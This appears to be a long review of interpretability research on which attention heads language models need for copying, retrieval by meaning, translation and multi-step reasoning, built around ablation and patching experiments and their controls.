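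Each task had 1,024 prompts, and the model scored a point if the first token of its answer was right. In the tasks that change the word, the experimenters left out pairs whose two words start with the same token, so that a model could not score by copying. They mean-ablated the heads at every position, using averages from 1,024 random documents, and removed progressively more heads from the top of each ranking. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows.

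| Heads removed | Copying nonsense | Translation, synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction heads | Survives | Falls |
| Token induction heads | Fails | Survives |

This is a double dissociation, so the results can't be explained just by one kind of task being more fragile. Each removal also acts as a control for the other. This control is stricter than removing random heads, because both sets rank high for some kind of copying and so are more like each other than either is like a random set. The gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest when about 80 concept induction heads were removed, or 8% of the model's 1,024 heads.

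The model could still copy ordinary English words such as "hospital" after either set of heads was removed, because it can copy them token by token or by meaning. Researchers who tested only ordinary words could therefore remove either set and wrongly conclude that it had no part in copying. If these are the only two routes, removing both sets together should stop the copying.

The full pattern appears only in the two Llama models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept induction heads also damaged nonsense copying, and the two rankings shared more heads. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token induction heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two kinds of head may still be partly fused in that model because it trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the others trained on at least 2 trillion.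 Several of OLMo-2-7B's top concept induction heads had high token scores earlier in training, which fits this idea, but Pythia's training record shows no clear pattern of this kind. In all four models, removing concept induction heads still harmed the meaning-based tasks much more than the surface ones.

The separation is also weaker for short words. Feucht and colleagues sorted French words by length in tokens, using 256 prompts per task, and found that removing concept induction heads from Llama-2-7B harmed the translation of single-token words less than that of two- or three-token words. Token induction heads may help when one token holds the whole meaning. This affects how widely the claim applies, because many common English words are single tokens.

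Translating a word list is also much easier to analyse than translating a sentence, because the list fixes the order of the answers and the model doesn't have to make the words agree grammatically. The experiment therefore shows which heads carry over word meanings, but not whether those heads are enough to translate connected text.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

A model that loses exact copying but keeps meanings should behave somewhat like the patient who read "parrot" for CANARY. Feucht and colleagues looked for this by showing Llama-2-7B a sentence twice and letting it write the sentence again. The intact model reproduced the sentence exactly. Without its top 32 token induction heads, 3% of the total, it kept most of the sense but changed the wording. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", and it dropped "not without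 pleasure".

One model, Llama-3-8B, gave a similar result with code. When it had to copy a four-line Python loop, it wrote a one-line command that does the same thing. The other three models also changed the code, but their versions were not equivalent to the original.

These are individual examples, with no count of how often paraphrasing occurs. Feucht and colleagues also chose to remove 32 heads because doing so produced the effect without stopping the copying altogether. Pythia-6.9B paraphrased badly with 32 heads removed and did better with only 16 removed.

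After 32 token induction heads were removed, the models had to write out a whole list of English words. Llama-3-8B copied the words but dropped the numbering, Llama-2-7B made up sentences that used the words, and OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B copied none of them. English copying did survive the removal in the scored task, but that task supplies nine correct answers and asks for the tenth. A model that can still continue a list in this way may be unable to produce one from the start.

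### What the concept heads carry

To translate correctly, a model needs information about both the word to translate and the target language. A wrong answer after heads are removed doesn't show which was lost, so Feucht and colleagues went back to patching. They took the outputs of the top concept induction heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish into Italian and put them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7B then often wrote the Chinese word for "child". The patch changed the answer's meaning but not its language, which suggests that these heads carry meaning in a form that the model can express in several languages. The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, the same number that best separated translation from nonsense copying.

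They repeated the experiment with function vector heads, which earlier research had identified as carrying information about the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Patching these from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model give the original word's meaning in English rather than Russian. This showed that function vector heads and concept induction heads supply different information, even though removing either set harmed translation and the other meaning-based tasks.

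These sets also partly overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score was also the top function vector head by a wide margin. Patching function vector heads from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese did not switch the output to Italian.

Follow-up work that did not involve removing heads also supports the split between meaning and form. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the weights of concept induction heads to transform Llama-2-7B's internal vectors, then tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. The word nearest to the result was correct in 80% of cases, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. Using the weights of token induction heads instead brought out spelling and word form, as in coding − code + dance = dancing.

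The two routes can also lead to different answers. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short texts that introduce a technician as "they", mention a customer as "she", and then need a pronoun for the technician. According to its analysis of attention heads, a localised route retrieves the occupation and its pronoun as one unit, while a more distributed, token-level route repeats the most recent pronoun. The localised route sometimes retrieves the wrong pronoun, because stereotypes about occupations use it too. If the token-level route is spread over many heads here, removing a few of them should do less damage than it did to nonsense copying.

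### Scoring what a head writes

When a model translates a list of words, concept induction heads transfer a word whose place in the context is clear, since the tenth translation matches the tenth word. In a long document, the model may also have to find the right passage by its meaning. For example, if one sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower and the question asks which character has been to France, the model has to use its knowledge that the tower is in France to connect the two.

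The retrieval score misses much of this process because it counts only literal copying. A head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and helps the model write "Yuki" does not score for doing so, even though the vector at "Eiffel Tower" may already contain information from earlier in the sentence.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, found that the top head's average retrieval score fell from 0.97 on a needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa, a benchmark of questions like the one about Yuki. They therefore score what a head writes. Their method, LOCOS, starts from the formula for a head's output. Let $y$ be the correct answer token, and let $u_y$ be the vector whose product with the final residual stream gives the logit of $y$. When the model is about to write $y$ at position $i$, the head's direct contribution from source position $j$ is

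$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y\cdot\left(W_O W_V x_j\right)$$

The factor after the attention weight measures how much the information from position $j$ raises the answer's logit. A head that gives a position 30% of its attention contributes nothing if what it writes doesn't affect that logit, and a head that gives it only 8% can contribute a lot if what it writes raises the logit strongly.

Some heads raise the answer's logit wherever they look, perhaps because the answer is a common word. To discount this, LOCOS subtracts what a stretch of ordinary context of the same length would contribute. If the relevant passage has $n$ of the $N$ tokens in the context, the score is

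$$S(h)=\text{average of }\left[\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{passage}}\phi_j\;-\;\frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{passage}}\phi_j\right]$$

where the average runs over the answer tokens that the model gets right, in tests that it passes. Gema and colleagues give an example with made-up numbers. A passage of 12 tokens in a context of 3,000 contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki". The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, but an average stretch of 12 contributes only 0.23. The score at that step is 4.47, so the head looks strongly tied to the passage even though most of its total contribution comes from elsewhere.

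The formula leaves out what later layers do with the head's output, so a head whose information becomes useful only after further processing will score too low.

### Removing the highest-scoring heads

Gema and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 800 NoLiMa questions that they had not used for the scoring. The contexts were 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. They measured answers by ROUGE-L, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the correct one.

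They call their removal method mean ablation, but they average a head's query rather than its output, as ordinary mean ablation would. The query is the vector $W_Q x_i$ that the head compares with earlier positions. With an average query, the head still reads and writes but spreads its attention roughly evenly, whatever the text contains.

The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401. The table shows its scores after 50 heads, about 4% of the total, were removed, using four different ways of choosing the heads.

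| How the ranking scored heads | Texts used for the ranking | ROUGE-L after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | Needle test | 0.292 |
| Literal copying | NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Attention to the passage | NoLiMa | 0.148 |
| Contribution to the answer (LOCOS) | NoLiMa | 0.000 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402 for every number of heads tried. After the LOCOS heads were removed, the model gave no correct words, although it could still do simple arithmetic and recall well-known facts. The scores of four of the other five models also fell to nearly zero, and Qwen3-32B's fell to 0.077.

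Choosing heads by their attention to the passage uses the same comparison as LOCOS, between the passage and an average stretch of context, but ignores what the heads write. With the same texts, removing heads chosen this way leaves Qwen3-8B's score 0.189 lower than removing heads chosen by literal copying. Also accounting for what the heads write, as LOCOS does, lowers the score by another 0.148, to the lowest possible value. Much of the gain in Qwen3-8B therefore comes from no longer requiring the attended token to match the answer.

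Ranking heads by what they write, as LOCOS does, also helped in Qwen3-32B, where the attention ranking left a score of 0.346, and in Gemma-3-12B. It made little difference in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, LOCOS did worse when more heads were removed. Removing 20 heads lowered the score to only 0.369 with LOCOS, compared with 0.118 with the attention ranking. The main advantage of LOCOS was that removing the heads it selected caused a severe loss in every model.

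### Is the result circular?

LOCOS selects heads that push the model towards the right answer, so removing them might lower the score even if they had nothing to do with finding the passage. Gema and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They argue that if it were right, removing any heads that contribute strongly to the answer should do just as much damage, wherever in the context their contribution comes from.

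They tested this by removing the bottom-ranked heads, whose scores are the most negative. They report that these heads contribute about as strongly to the answer's logit as the top-ranked ones, but mainly from outside the passage. In all six models, removing up to 50 of them did no more harm than removing random heads.

This control is less decisive than it looks. A head also gets a negative score if it makes the answer less likely when it attends to the passage, and removing such a head should help the model. The averaged query may also affect the two groups unequally. A head that draws on the whole context might keep much of its contribution when it attends evenly, whereas a head that must pick out one passage loses nearly all of it.

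The attention ranking is a better answer to the objection because it doesn't depend on whether a head pushes towards the right answer, so it can't be circular in this way. Removing its top heads still caused large losses in several models, so at least part of the damage must come from losing access to the passage.

The ranking is less reliable for single heads. Gema and colleagues patched heads one at a time from a run with the passage into a run where the passage was missing or scrambled, and measured how much each head restored the answer. Only two of the ten most effective heads in Qwen3-8B were among the top ten by LOCOS, and three in Gemma-3-12B. They conclude that the top LOCOS heads matter as a group, but not necessarily individually.

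### Do the heads found by LOCOS serve only meaning?

Gema and colleagues removed the same heads and ran an ordinary needle test. Literal retrieval fell in five of the six models, so the heads do not serve only retrieval by meaning. The NoLiMa score fell faster in every model. Gema and colleagues infer that some of the heads serve both kinds of retrieval and others serve only retrieval by meaning.

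The same result could arise even if there are no heads of the second kind. NoLiMa is the harder test (the intact model scores 0.401), so moderate damage to retrieval in general might lower scores there first. Ruling this out would require a set of heads whose removal stops literal retrieval but spares retrieval by meaning. The literal-copying heads come closer to that, but removing 50 of them still lowered Qwen3-8B's NoLiMa score by 27%.

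The word lists gave a much cleaner split, probably because each of those tasks could depend on a single route. To answer a question like the one about Yuki, the model has to find the sentence by its meaning and then copy a name exactly, so heads that fetch the name would matter in a literal test too.

The two studies may also have found heads that work at different stages. Concept induction heads are concentrated in the early-middle layers of the models that Feucht, Todd and colleagues tested. The strongest LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B are in layers 29 to 34 of 36. LOCOS favours late heads because it counts only direct effects on the answer, but single-head patching also pointed to the upper layers. A model could use early heads to pass on what a passage means and late heads to turn the result into an answer. Testing this would require measuring both scores in the same model.

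Distance also limits what removal experiments can show. In Oskin (2026), *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, unmodified models could use a passage that the question described without sharing any words with it in 95% of cases when the passage was close to the question. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate was between 0% and 16% in every model measured, including one with 70 billion parameters. A rate this low has little room to fall when heads are removed, so removal can't show which heads long-range retrieval by meaning would need.

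## Which heads does a model need to translate?

To translate a sentence, a model has to identify the task as translation, write in the right language and keep the meaning. Concept induction heads carry over the meanings of words. Patching them changed which word a model wrote but not the language it wrote in. The choice of language must therefore depend on something else, and researchers have looked for other heads that control it.

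### Translating single words

In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with single-word translation, where the answer is often one token. A typical prompt for Llama-2-7B gives the word "cloud", labelled as English, followed by an empty slot labelled as Chinese. They kept only words that the model translated correctly, then wrote a second version of each prompt with "Nothing" in place of the target language's name.

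To rank the heads, researchers ran the model on the real prompt but gave one head at a time the output it had in the "Nothing" version. They held the other heads at their normal outputs and measured the change in the logit of the correct word. Fewer than 5% of the heads changed this logit by more than 1%. Most of these heads were in layers 12 to 20 or in the last two of the model's 32 layers.

The researchers removed heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over the "Nothing" prompts. This average keeps the output common to all prompts with this layout but contains no request for Chinese. English-to-Chinese accuracy fell steeply as the researchers removed heads starting from the top of the ranking, while removing random heads changed it by no more than 2%.

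The ranking and the removal test used the same set of words, which favours the top-ranked heads. But the heads don't seem to be specific to those words, because mostly the same ones mattered for other languages. Translation directions with the same source or target language shared more than 60% of their important heads, and the two directions of one language pair shared more than 70%.

The heads that matter for translation can change with further training. Zhang and colleagues found that training Llama-2-7B on another billion tokens of web text changed the ranking of heads considerably, while fine-tuning on translation examples barely changed it. Retrieval heads seem more stable under further training.

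Some of the important heads attended to the word to translate, some to labels such as the name of the language, and some to neighbouring tokens. The "Nothing" prompts remove both the request to translate and the choice of Chinese, so they can't show whether a head helps to choose the language or to produce a translation at all.

### Scoring whole sentences

BLEU, the overlap score from the early translation experiments, is based on how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in a human translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. If the human translation is in French, a perfect German translation and nonsense both score close to 0. A fall in BLEU therefore doesn't show whether a model is writing in the wrong language or getting the meaning wrong.

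Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues also evaluated the output in *Translation Heads* with MetricX-24 and a program that identifies the output's language. MetricX-24 is a neural network that rates translations from 0 (best) to 25 (worst), and its ratings agree closely with human judgements.

### Separating the choice of language from the meaning

They also designed two kinds of corrupted prompt. An intact prompt has five sentences, each with its translation, and then a new sentence to translate. It contains no instruction, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Suppose the examples are in English and their translations in French.

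- To find language heads, the experimenters replace each French translation with a correct translation into some other language, perhaps Japanese for one and Russian for the next. The examples still pair sentences with the same meaning, but nothing indicates that the answer should be in French.
- To find translation heads, they replace each French translation with an unrelated French sentence. The examples still indicate French, but not that the answer should mean the same as the question.

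They then patch one head at a time. If $\tilde c$ is the corrupted prompt, $\bar a_h$ the average output of head $h$ over intact prompts, and $y$ the correct next token, the score is

$$\Delta_h=\log p\big(y\mid\tilde c,\;a_h\leftarrow\bar a_h\big)-\log p\big(y\mid\tilde c\big)$$

A score of 0.7 means the patch doubled the probability of the correct token. A score near 0 means the head's average output adds nothing that was missing from the corrupted prompt.

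A translated sentence has many tokens, and most of them are poor places to measure this. Once the model has read the first half of a French translation, it can predict much of the rest even from a corrupted prompt. Lasnier and colleagues therefore feed it the correct translation token by token under both prompts, and patch at the position where the two predictions differ most:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P(\cdot\mid c,\,y_{<i})\,\Big\|\,P(\cdot\mid\tilde c,\,y_{<i})\Big)$$

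Here $c$ is the intact prompt, $y_{<i}$ is the translation up to that point, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The choice made little difference to the ranking. Patching at the first token gave nearly the same top heads, and a single worked example was enough to find them.

The study covered translation into and out of English for ten languages, or 20 directions in all: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof. In Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, 5 to 10 heads, about 1% of the total, stood out for each kind of corruption. Mostly the same heads stood out in every direction, and there was little overlap between the language heads and the translation heads.

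### Removing each kind of head

For the removal tests, Lasnier and colleagues used new sentences and a prompt that explicitly told the model to translate from one named language into another. They zero-ablated the top heads of each kind, starting at 1%. As a control, they removed the same total number of random heads, drawing a new set for each output. Removing even 1% of the chosen heads lowered translation quality substantially, and clearly more than removing random heads did.

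The paper gives four examples of Gemma-3-12B translating from English into French.

| Source text | Without 1% of language heads | Without 1% of translation heads |
|---|---|---|
| A pledge to cut carbon emissions | Starts in French, passes through Spanish, ends in English | Complete French translation |
| Mice that are no longer diabetic | French, without the closing "he added" | French, without the closing "he added" |
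| Two sentences on the goal of science | English text about the scientific method | One short French sentence, with most of the content missing |
| Aristarchus on the Solar System | Changes from French to English after the name | Complete French translation |

In the first example, the damaged model began a sentence in correct French but switched to Spanish and then English partway through, writing "de dióxido de carbono per unit of GDP". The output evidently still conveyed the content of the source. This mixing of languages within sentences is why BLEU fell so sharply without the language heads.

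Lasnier and colleagues conclude that language heads control the language and translation heads preserve the meaning. The examples support this as a description of what each group mainly does, but the roles overlap. Without language heads, the model lost the content of the science passage as well as the language. Without translation heads, it often repeated the source sentence, according to the paper's description of the results, which means an English source produces English output instead of French.

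The averages also can't show that translations keep their meaning when language heads are removed. BLEU gives almost no credit to a sentence that has the right meaning but is in the wrong language, so for translation out of English, the evidence that meaning is kept comes mainly from examples. The evidence about which language the model writes in is stronger, because the language identification program measures this directly.

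### Why English behaves differently

Which heads matter more depends on the direction of translation. When Gemma-3-12B translated out of English, removing language heads made quality collapse, while removing translation heads lowered it gradually. When it translated into English, removing translation heads severely damaged quality, while removing language heads lowered it gradually. In this direction, the output stayed in English whichever heads were removed.

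Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to English, because most of its training text was in English, and that language heads override this default. In the patching experiments, restoring a language head had a smaller effect when the target was English, which fits this explanation because a model that defaults to English should need little help to write it.

Language heads contribute to translation into English too, since removing them lowered quality even though the output was still in English. They may also carry part of the information that the task is translation.

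### Adding the heads' output instead of removing it

To test whether the heads' output is also enough to start a translation, Lasnier and colleagues gave the model a sentence marked as a question and an empty slot for the answer, with no instruction or examples. They averaged the top heads' outputs over prompts that did have examples, then added these averages to the residual stream at each new token.

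Using 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads, Gemma-3-12B translated at least as well as it did with an explicit instruction. It scored 34.9 BLEU on average, compared with 37.5 with five worked examples in the prompt.

Adding the outputs of only one kind of head gave worse results. In five published English-to-French examples, adding only the translation heads' outputs produced an accurate translation every time, but two were in Chinese and one was in Spanish. Adding only the language heads' outputs always produced French, but the model wrote a proper translation in three examples and only "Vrai" ("True") in the other two.

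These three successes may help explain why removing translation heads does less harm when the source is English. If the language heads push the model towards French straight after an English sentence, translating that sentence is a natural way to continue. For translation into English, the push towards the target language is weak or unnecessary, so the model has to rely on the translation heads to identify the task.

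The translation heads' average output from one translation direction also worked about as well in another, while the language heads' output determined the target language. Wolof was an exception, probably because the model writes it poorly. The researchers also converted the average output of the top language head in Gemma-3-4B into its nearest tokens. For Portuguese these included "Brazilian" and "Portugal", and for Swahili "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The top translation head's output converted to a jumble of tokens from different scripts and languages.

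An average over many sentences can't contain the meaning of the sentence the model is translating. The added outputs must therefore work as an instruction, roughly "write something equivalent to the source, in French", while other components supply the content. The ranking method also patches in averages, so it is biased against heads that carry content. If a head carries a different word each time, its average output contains very little of any one word, so the head would score close to 0 even if the model couldn't translate without it.

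On this interpretation, translation heads preserve meaning by keeping the model on the task of translating, while other heads, perhaps concept induction heads, carry the words themselves. This would also explain why the damaged model repeats the source, since a model that can read a sentence but has lost the instruction to translate may well copy it.

### Do the same heads serve other tasks?

Lasnier and colleagues measured no other ability after the removals, so their experiment can't show whether the chosen heads matter only for translation.

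In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) directly tested which heads a model needs to translate. They hypothesize that a language model translates by reading the source into an interlingua, a neutral representation of meaning between two languages, and then writing from it, using the same machinery it uses to read and write in a single language.

They chose heads by swapping the source sentence. Take a sentence and its correct translation $r$ into German. One prompt contains that sentence, and the other is identical except that it contains an unrelated sentence. The model's preference for the matching source is

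$$M=\log p(r\mid\text{matching source})-\log p(r\mid\text{unrelated source})$$

A head scores highly if replacing its output for the unrelated source with its output for the matching source raises $M$. Patching every head separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect from a gradient, much as Michel and colleagues did with their switches. They calculated scores for 56 translation directions among eight languages in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

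Brinton and colleagues call the top heads "translation heads", but in a wider sense than Lasnier and colleagues do. The method finds heads that carry the content of the sentence. The language and the task are the same in both prompts, so a head that carries only those gives nearly the same output for both and scores close to 0.

These heads have a much larger effect in translation than in copying. A control test replaced the translation with a copy of the source sentence. For the ten most translation-specific heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the average effect was about 7.5 times as large in translation as in copying, and for the ten in Aya-23-8B, about 5 times as large. All ten of the Llama heads are in layers 13 and 14 of 32, and nine of them ranked among the top 30 in all 56 translation directions.

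Part of this gap may arise because copying is easy. If the model is already nearly certain of each token, no single head can raise the probability much, and gradient-based estimates come out small.

### Removing ten heads from each model

For each target language, Brinton and colleagues mean-ablated the ten heads that most favoured correct translations (1% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B). BLEU fell in all eight languages in both models, roughly twice as much as when they removed ten random heads from the same layers.

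A factor of two is a much smaller margin than Zhang and colleagues found, but the control is also much stricter. If most of the chosen heads lie in two or three layers, random heads from those layers probably include others that help with translation. The comparison therefore probably understates how much the chosen heads matter. It also implies that about half of the BLEU loss could come from removing almost any ten heads in that part of the model.

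They next tested the models with heads removed on GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice general-knowledge questions in many languages, with 400 questions in each language. They measured how much more probable the model made the right answer than a wrong one. Removing the translation heads reduced this margin more than removing random heads did, although the task involves no translation.

The third test used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. The score is the log probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The table gives averages over the eight languages, including results for the ten heads that most reduced the probability of correct translations.

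| | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-23-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in the intact model | 8.64 | 7.08 |
| Change without ten heads that favour translation | −0.092 | −0.026 |
| Change without ten random heads from the same layers | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| Change without ten heads that oppose translation | +0.179 | +0.072 |
| Change without ten random heads from those layers | −0.006 | −0.024 |

Removing the heads that favour translation changed the margin by about 1% in Llama and by less in Aya, where removing random heads did more harm. Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is no larger than the control's. They rely instead on its consistent direction, since the margin fell in all eight languages in both models. But removing random heads also lowered the margin in seven of the eight languages in each model, so the consistency is weak evidence too.

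The heads that hinder translation are better evidence for shared machinery. Removing them strengthened both models' preference for grammatical sentences in every language, while removing random heads had little effect on average. Some heads therefore seem to make correct output less likely whether or not the model is translating.

### What the replacement averages may add

Some of the harm may have come from the averages that replaced the heads' outputs. Brinton and colleagues computed these averages over translation prompts, and they describe no others for the tests in a single language. If they used the same averages there, the model was answering multiple-choice questions with each removed head's output replaced by its average from translation.

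Experiments by Lasnier and colleagues suggest that this could matter, since adding the average outputs of a few heads was enough to make a model translate without an instruction. They selected heads differently, so the same outputs may not be involved. But a model that receives signals typical of translation might answer questions less well even if the removed heads don't normally contribute to question answering.

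The random control doesn't fully exclude this possibility. The random heads received averages from the same prompts, but they presumably carry less information about translation, so their averages would disturb the model less. Repeating the test with averages taken over multiple-choice questions would settle the matter, because removing the heads would then take away what they contribute to a particular question without adding anything typical of another task.

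### How much of translation is general machinery?

Brinton and colleagues have two further lines of evidence that don't involve removing heads. They tried to predict BLEU for each pair of languages from two numbers, the model's question-answering accuracy in the source language and in the target language. Across 18 languages, these explained 74% of the variation for Llama-3.1-8B and 51% for Aya-23-8B. Adding a term for the combination of the two languages barely improved the prediction. You would expect this if models have no special mechanism for each pair, although languages with more training text would tend to score well on both measures anyway.

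They also trained models further on Xhosa, which the models had seen little of. One version of this training used untranslated text, mostly in Xhosa with some English, French and German, and the other used Xhosa sentences paired with English translations. The table gives BLEU scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Direction | Before training | After untranslated text | After translated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
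| Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| English to Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |

For translation from Xhosa into English, untranslated text gave nearly all the improvement that translated pairs gave, so learning to read Xhosa was enough. For translation from English into Xhosa, it gave only about 40% of the improvement. But in a smaller Aya model, untranslated text gave 73% of the improvement into English and slightly more improvement than translated pairs into Xhosa.

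Brinton and colleagues conclude that translation largely reuses mechanisms that models also use for tasks in a single language. They don't claim that these are the only mechanisms involved, and they note that the heads are not completely independent of the task, given the small effect on grammar. Their patching also covered only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss heads that act earlier, while the model processes the sentence.

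The conclusion is compatible with the results of Lasnier and colleagues. Heads that carry a sentence's content would be useful for answering questions as well as for translating, whereas heads that carry the request for French might matter little when no one has asked for a translation. The second claim is untested, but researchers could test it by removing language heads and checking whether the model still answers French questions in French.

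### Heads that follow the source word by word

Other researchers have looked for heads whose attention moves through the source sentence as the model translates it. *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that certain heads are specifically responsible for mapping source tokens to target tokens. When the model is about to write "chat" in a French translation of "The cat is asleep", such a head would attend to "cat".

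*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) describes how to score heads by how often their attention peaks on the right source word. Another language model first marks which source word each translated word corresponds to. The score resembles the retrieval score for copying, except that the source and translated words don't have to be the same.

A live speech-translation system built on Gemma-4 used the top eight heads for each language pair. The system drafts a few words at a time and keeps only those for which the heads' attention stays within the speech received so far. With a delay of about two seconds, it scored 28.8 BLEU for English to German, above the baseline system's 22.4, but 36.0 for English to Chinese, below the baseline's 40.9. The attention of these heads contains useful information about word order, but reading their attention doesn't test whether the model itself needs them.

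In a diagnostic test of that system, only about 17% of the attention went to the source sentence, and most of the rest went to other parts of the prompt. The system therefore looks for the attention peak only within the source, unlike the original retrieval score.

According to Lasnier and colleagues, Liu and colleagues showed that token alignment heads matter for translation by removing them. Heads that track single words could plausibly carry the content that the average outputs in *Translation Heads* can't contain.

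*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a related method on needle tests in which the answer is a translation of the needle. It also relies on another language model to match pieces of the answer to pieces of the needle, so the ranking might depend on which model does the matching. The choice made little difference in Qwen2.5-7B, where two matching models gave identical lists of the top 50 heads for English and lists with 48 heads in common for Chinese. However, a human check found a recurring error in which the matching model matched pieces of the needle to comments that were not part of the translation.

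### Are there heads for particular languages?

The language heads in Gemma-3-12B were mostly the same for every target language, so a typical one helps to select French when the prompt requires French and Hindi when it requires Hindi.

*Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* (2021) studied a model built only to translate from many languages into one. Few heads were specific to one language pair, and most of the important heads served all the languages. Removing about 30% of the heads reduced translation quality very little.

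Naufil (2026) repeated the search in Aya-23-8B in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* He masked the 32 heads in each of 12 later layers, one at a time, and tested the model on 500 questions about short passages in English and the same 500 in Hindi. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the answers. Some heads affected only English, some only Hindi, some both and some neither.

The experiment involved 768 comparisons, with no reported test for chance. One changed answer moves the accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, so some heads would appear to affect only one language by luck. In one example, masking any one of eight heads made the model name soluble rather than insoluble uranium compounds as the greater risk. All eight are unlikely to specialise in that distinction, which suggests that small disruptions could change some answers. The test measured question answering, so even heads specific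 to Hindi might play no part in translation.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Focusing on Language*, report both language-specific and language-general heads in Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Their method estimates every head's importance from one forward and one backward pass through the model. They found that language-specific heads guide a model towards text in the target language and reduce output in the wrong one. The language heads in *Translation Heads* have a similar function but are less specialised by language. This disagreement may come partly from how the heads were ranked. Scoring each language separately brings out differences between languages, whereas corrupting the examples brings out heads that respond to any requested language.

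### How far the lists agree

Rankings of heads agree well across languages when they come from the same method, but only partly when they come from different methods. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods compare different things.

| Study | What differs between the compared prompts | What the top heads probably carry |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the prompt names the target language | The choice of language and the request to translate |
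| *Translation Heads*, language heads | The language of the example answers | The choice of language |
| *Translation Heads*, translation heads | Whether the example answers match their sources | The request to translate |
| Brinton and colleagues | The sentence to translate | The content of that sentence |

Lasnier and colleagues compared their lists of heads for English-to-Chinese translation in Llama-2-7B with earlier lists. Four of the top five heads that Zhang and colleagues had found were language heads. The table would suggest this result, since the "Nothing" prompts leave out the name of the language. The eighth head on Zhang and colleagues' list was the third-ranked translation head.

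But the top head in that earlier ranking had almost no effect in the new test. It is in the model's last layer, where a head can influence only the next token the model writes. It may therefore carry the answer word itself, which would disappear from an average over many sentences.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues used activation patching on whole sentences to find 12 heads that mattered for translation in the same model. They wanted to stop models from repeating themselves or answering in the wrong language. Three of their top five heads were also among the top five that Lasnier and colleagues found for translating English to Chinese. Two lists of five heads chosen at random from the model's 1,024 would almost never share even one. Wang and colleagues' method of intervening on the heads reduced answers in the wrong language, but Lasnier and colleagues report that it did not improve translation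 quality.

The token alignment heads that Liu and colleagues identified in a small Qwen model did not appear in the new lists. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the different aims of the two methods. A more specific possible explanation is that averaging misses these heads, because a head that follows the source word by word writes something different at each step.

Brinton and colleagues list heads from other models, so the positions of those heads can't be compared with these. Llama-2-7B would be a good model for testing whether separate heads carry content and instructions, since researchers have already ranked its concept induction heads, language heads and translation heads. If they do, removing the concept induction heads should produce fluent sentences in the right language with the wrong content, and removing the translation heads should more often produce copies of the source.

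## Which heads does a model need for reasoning in several steps?

Copying and translation start from something already in the text, either a string of tokens or the meaning of a sentence. Reasoning in several steps also needs results that are not in the text until the model works them out. For example, if rolls come in bags of 6, and Ines buys 4 bags and gives away 9 rolls, the number she has left depends on the total she bought, 24, which is not given in the problem.

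A model can write out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. For the rolls, it might look like this:

| What the model writes | Operation |
|---|---|
| Each bag holds 6 rolls, and Ines buys 4 bags. | Finding facts in the problem |
| 4 × 6 = 24. | Combining two facts |
| She gives away 9, so 24 − 9 = 15. | Carrying the 24 forward and combining it with another fact |
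| The answer is 15. | Carrying the 15 forward |

If the model answers directly, it must work out "15" while predicting a single token, so the 24 can exist only in its internal vectors. With a chain of thought, the 24 becomes part of the text, and heads can attend to it like any other token. The model then carries the result forward partly by copying, and removing retrieval heads harms answers reached through a chain of thought.

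Accuracy on the final answer is a harsh measure of reasoning because one wrong step can make every later step wrong, just as one wrong token makes a copied identifier wrong. Models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, but mild damage of any kind can still look like a loss of reasoning. Nam and colleagues also found that mathematics seems to use more of a model's heads than syntax does. Even random removals should therefore hurt reasoning considerably.

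### Do different steps need different heads?

In *How to Think Step-by-Step* (2024), Dutta, Singh and colleagues looked for the heads that perform each kind of reasoning step in Llama-2-7B. They used puzzles like "Every zorp is a blick. Fae is a zorp. Is Fae a blick?" The categories are invented so that the model can't recall the answer from its training data.

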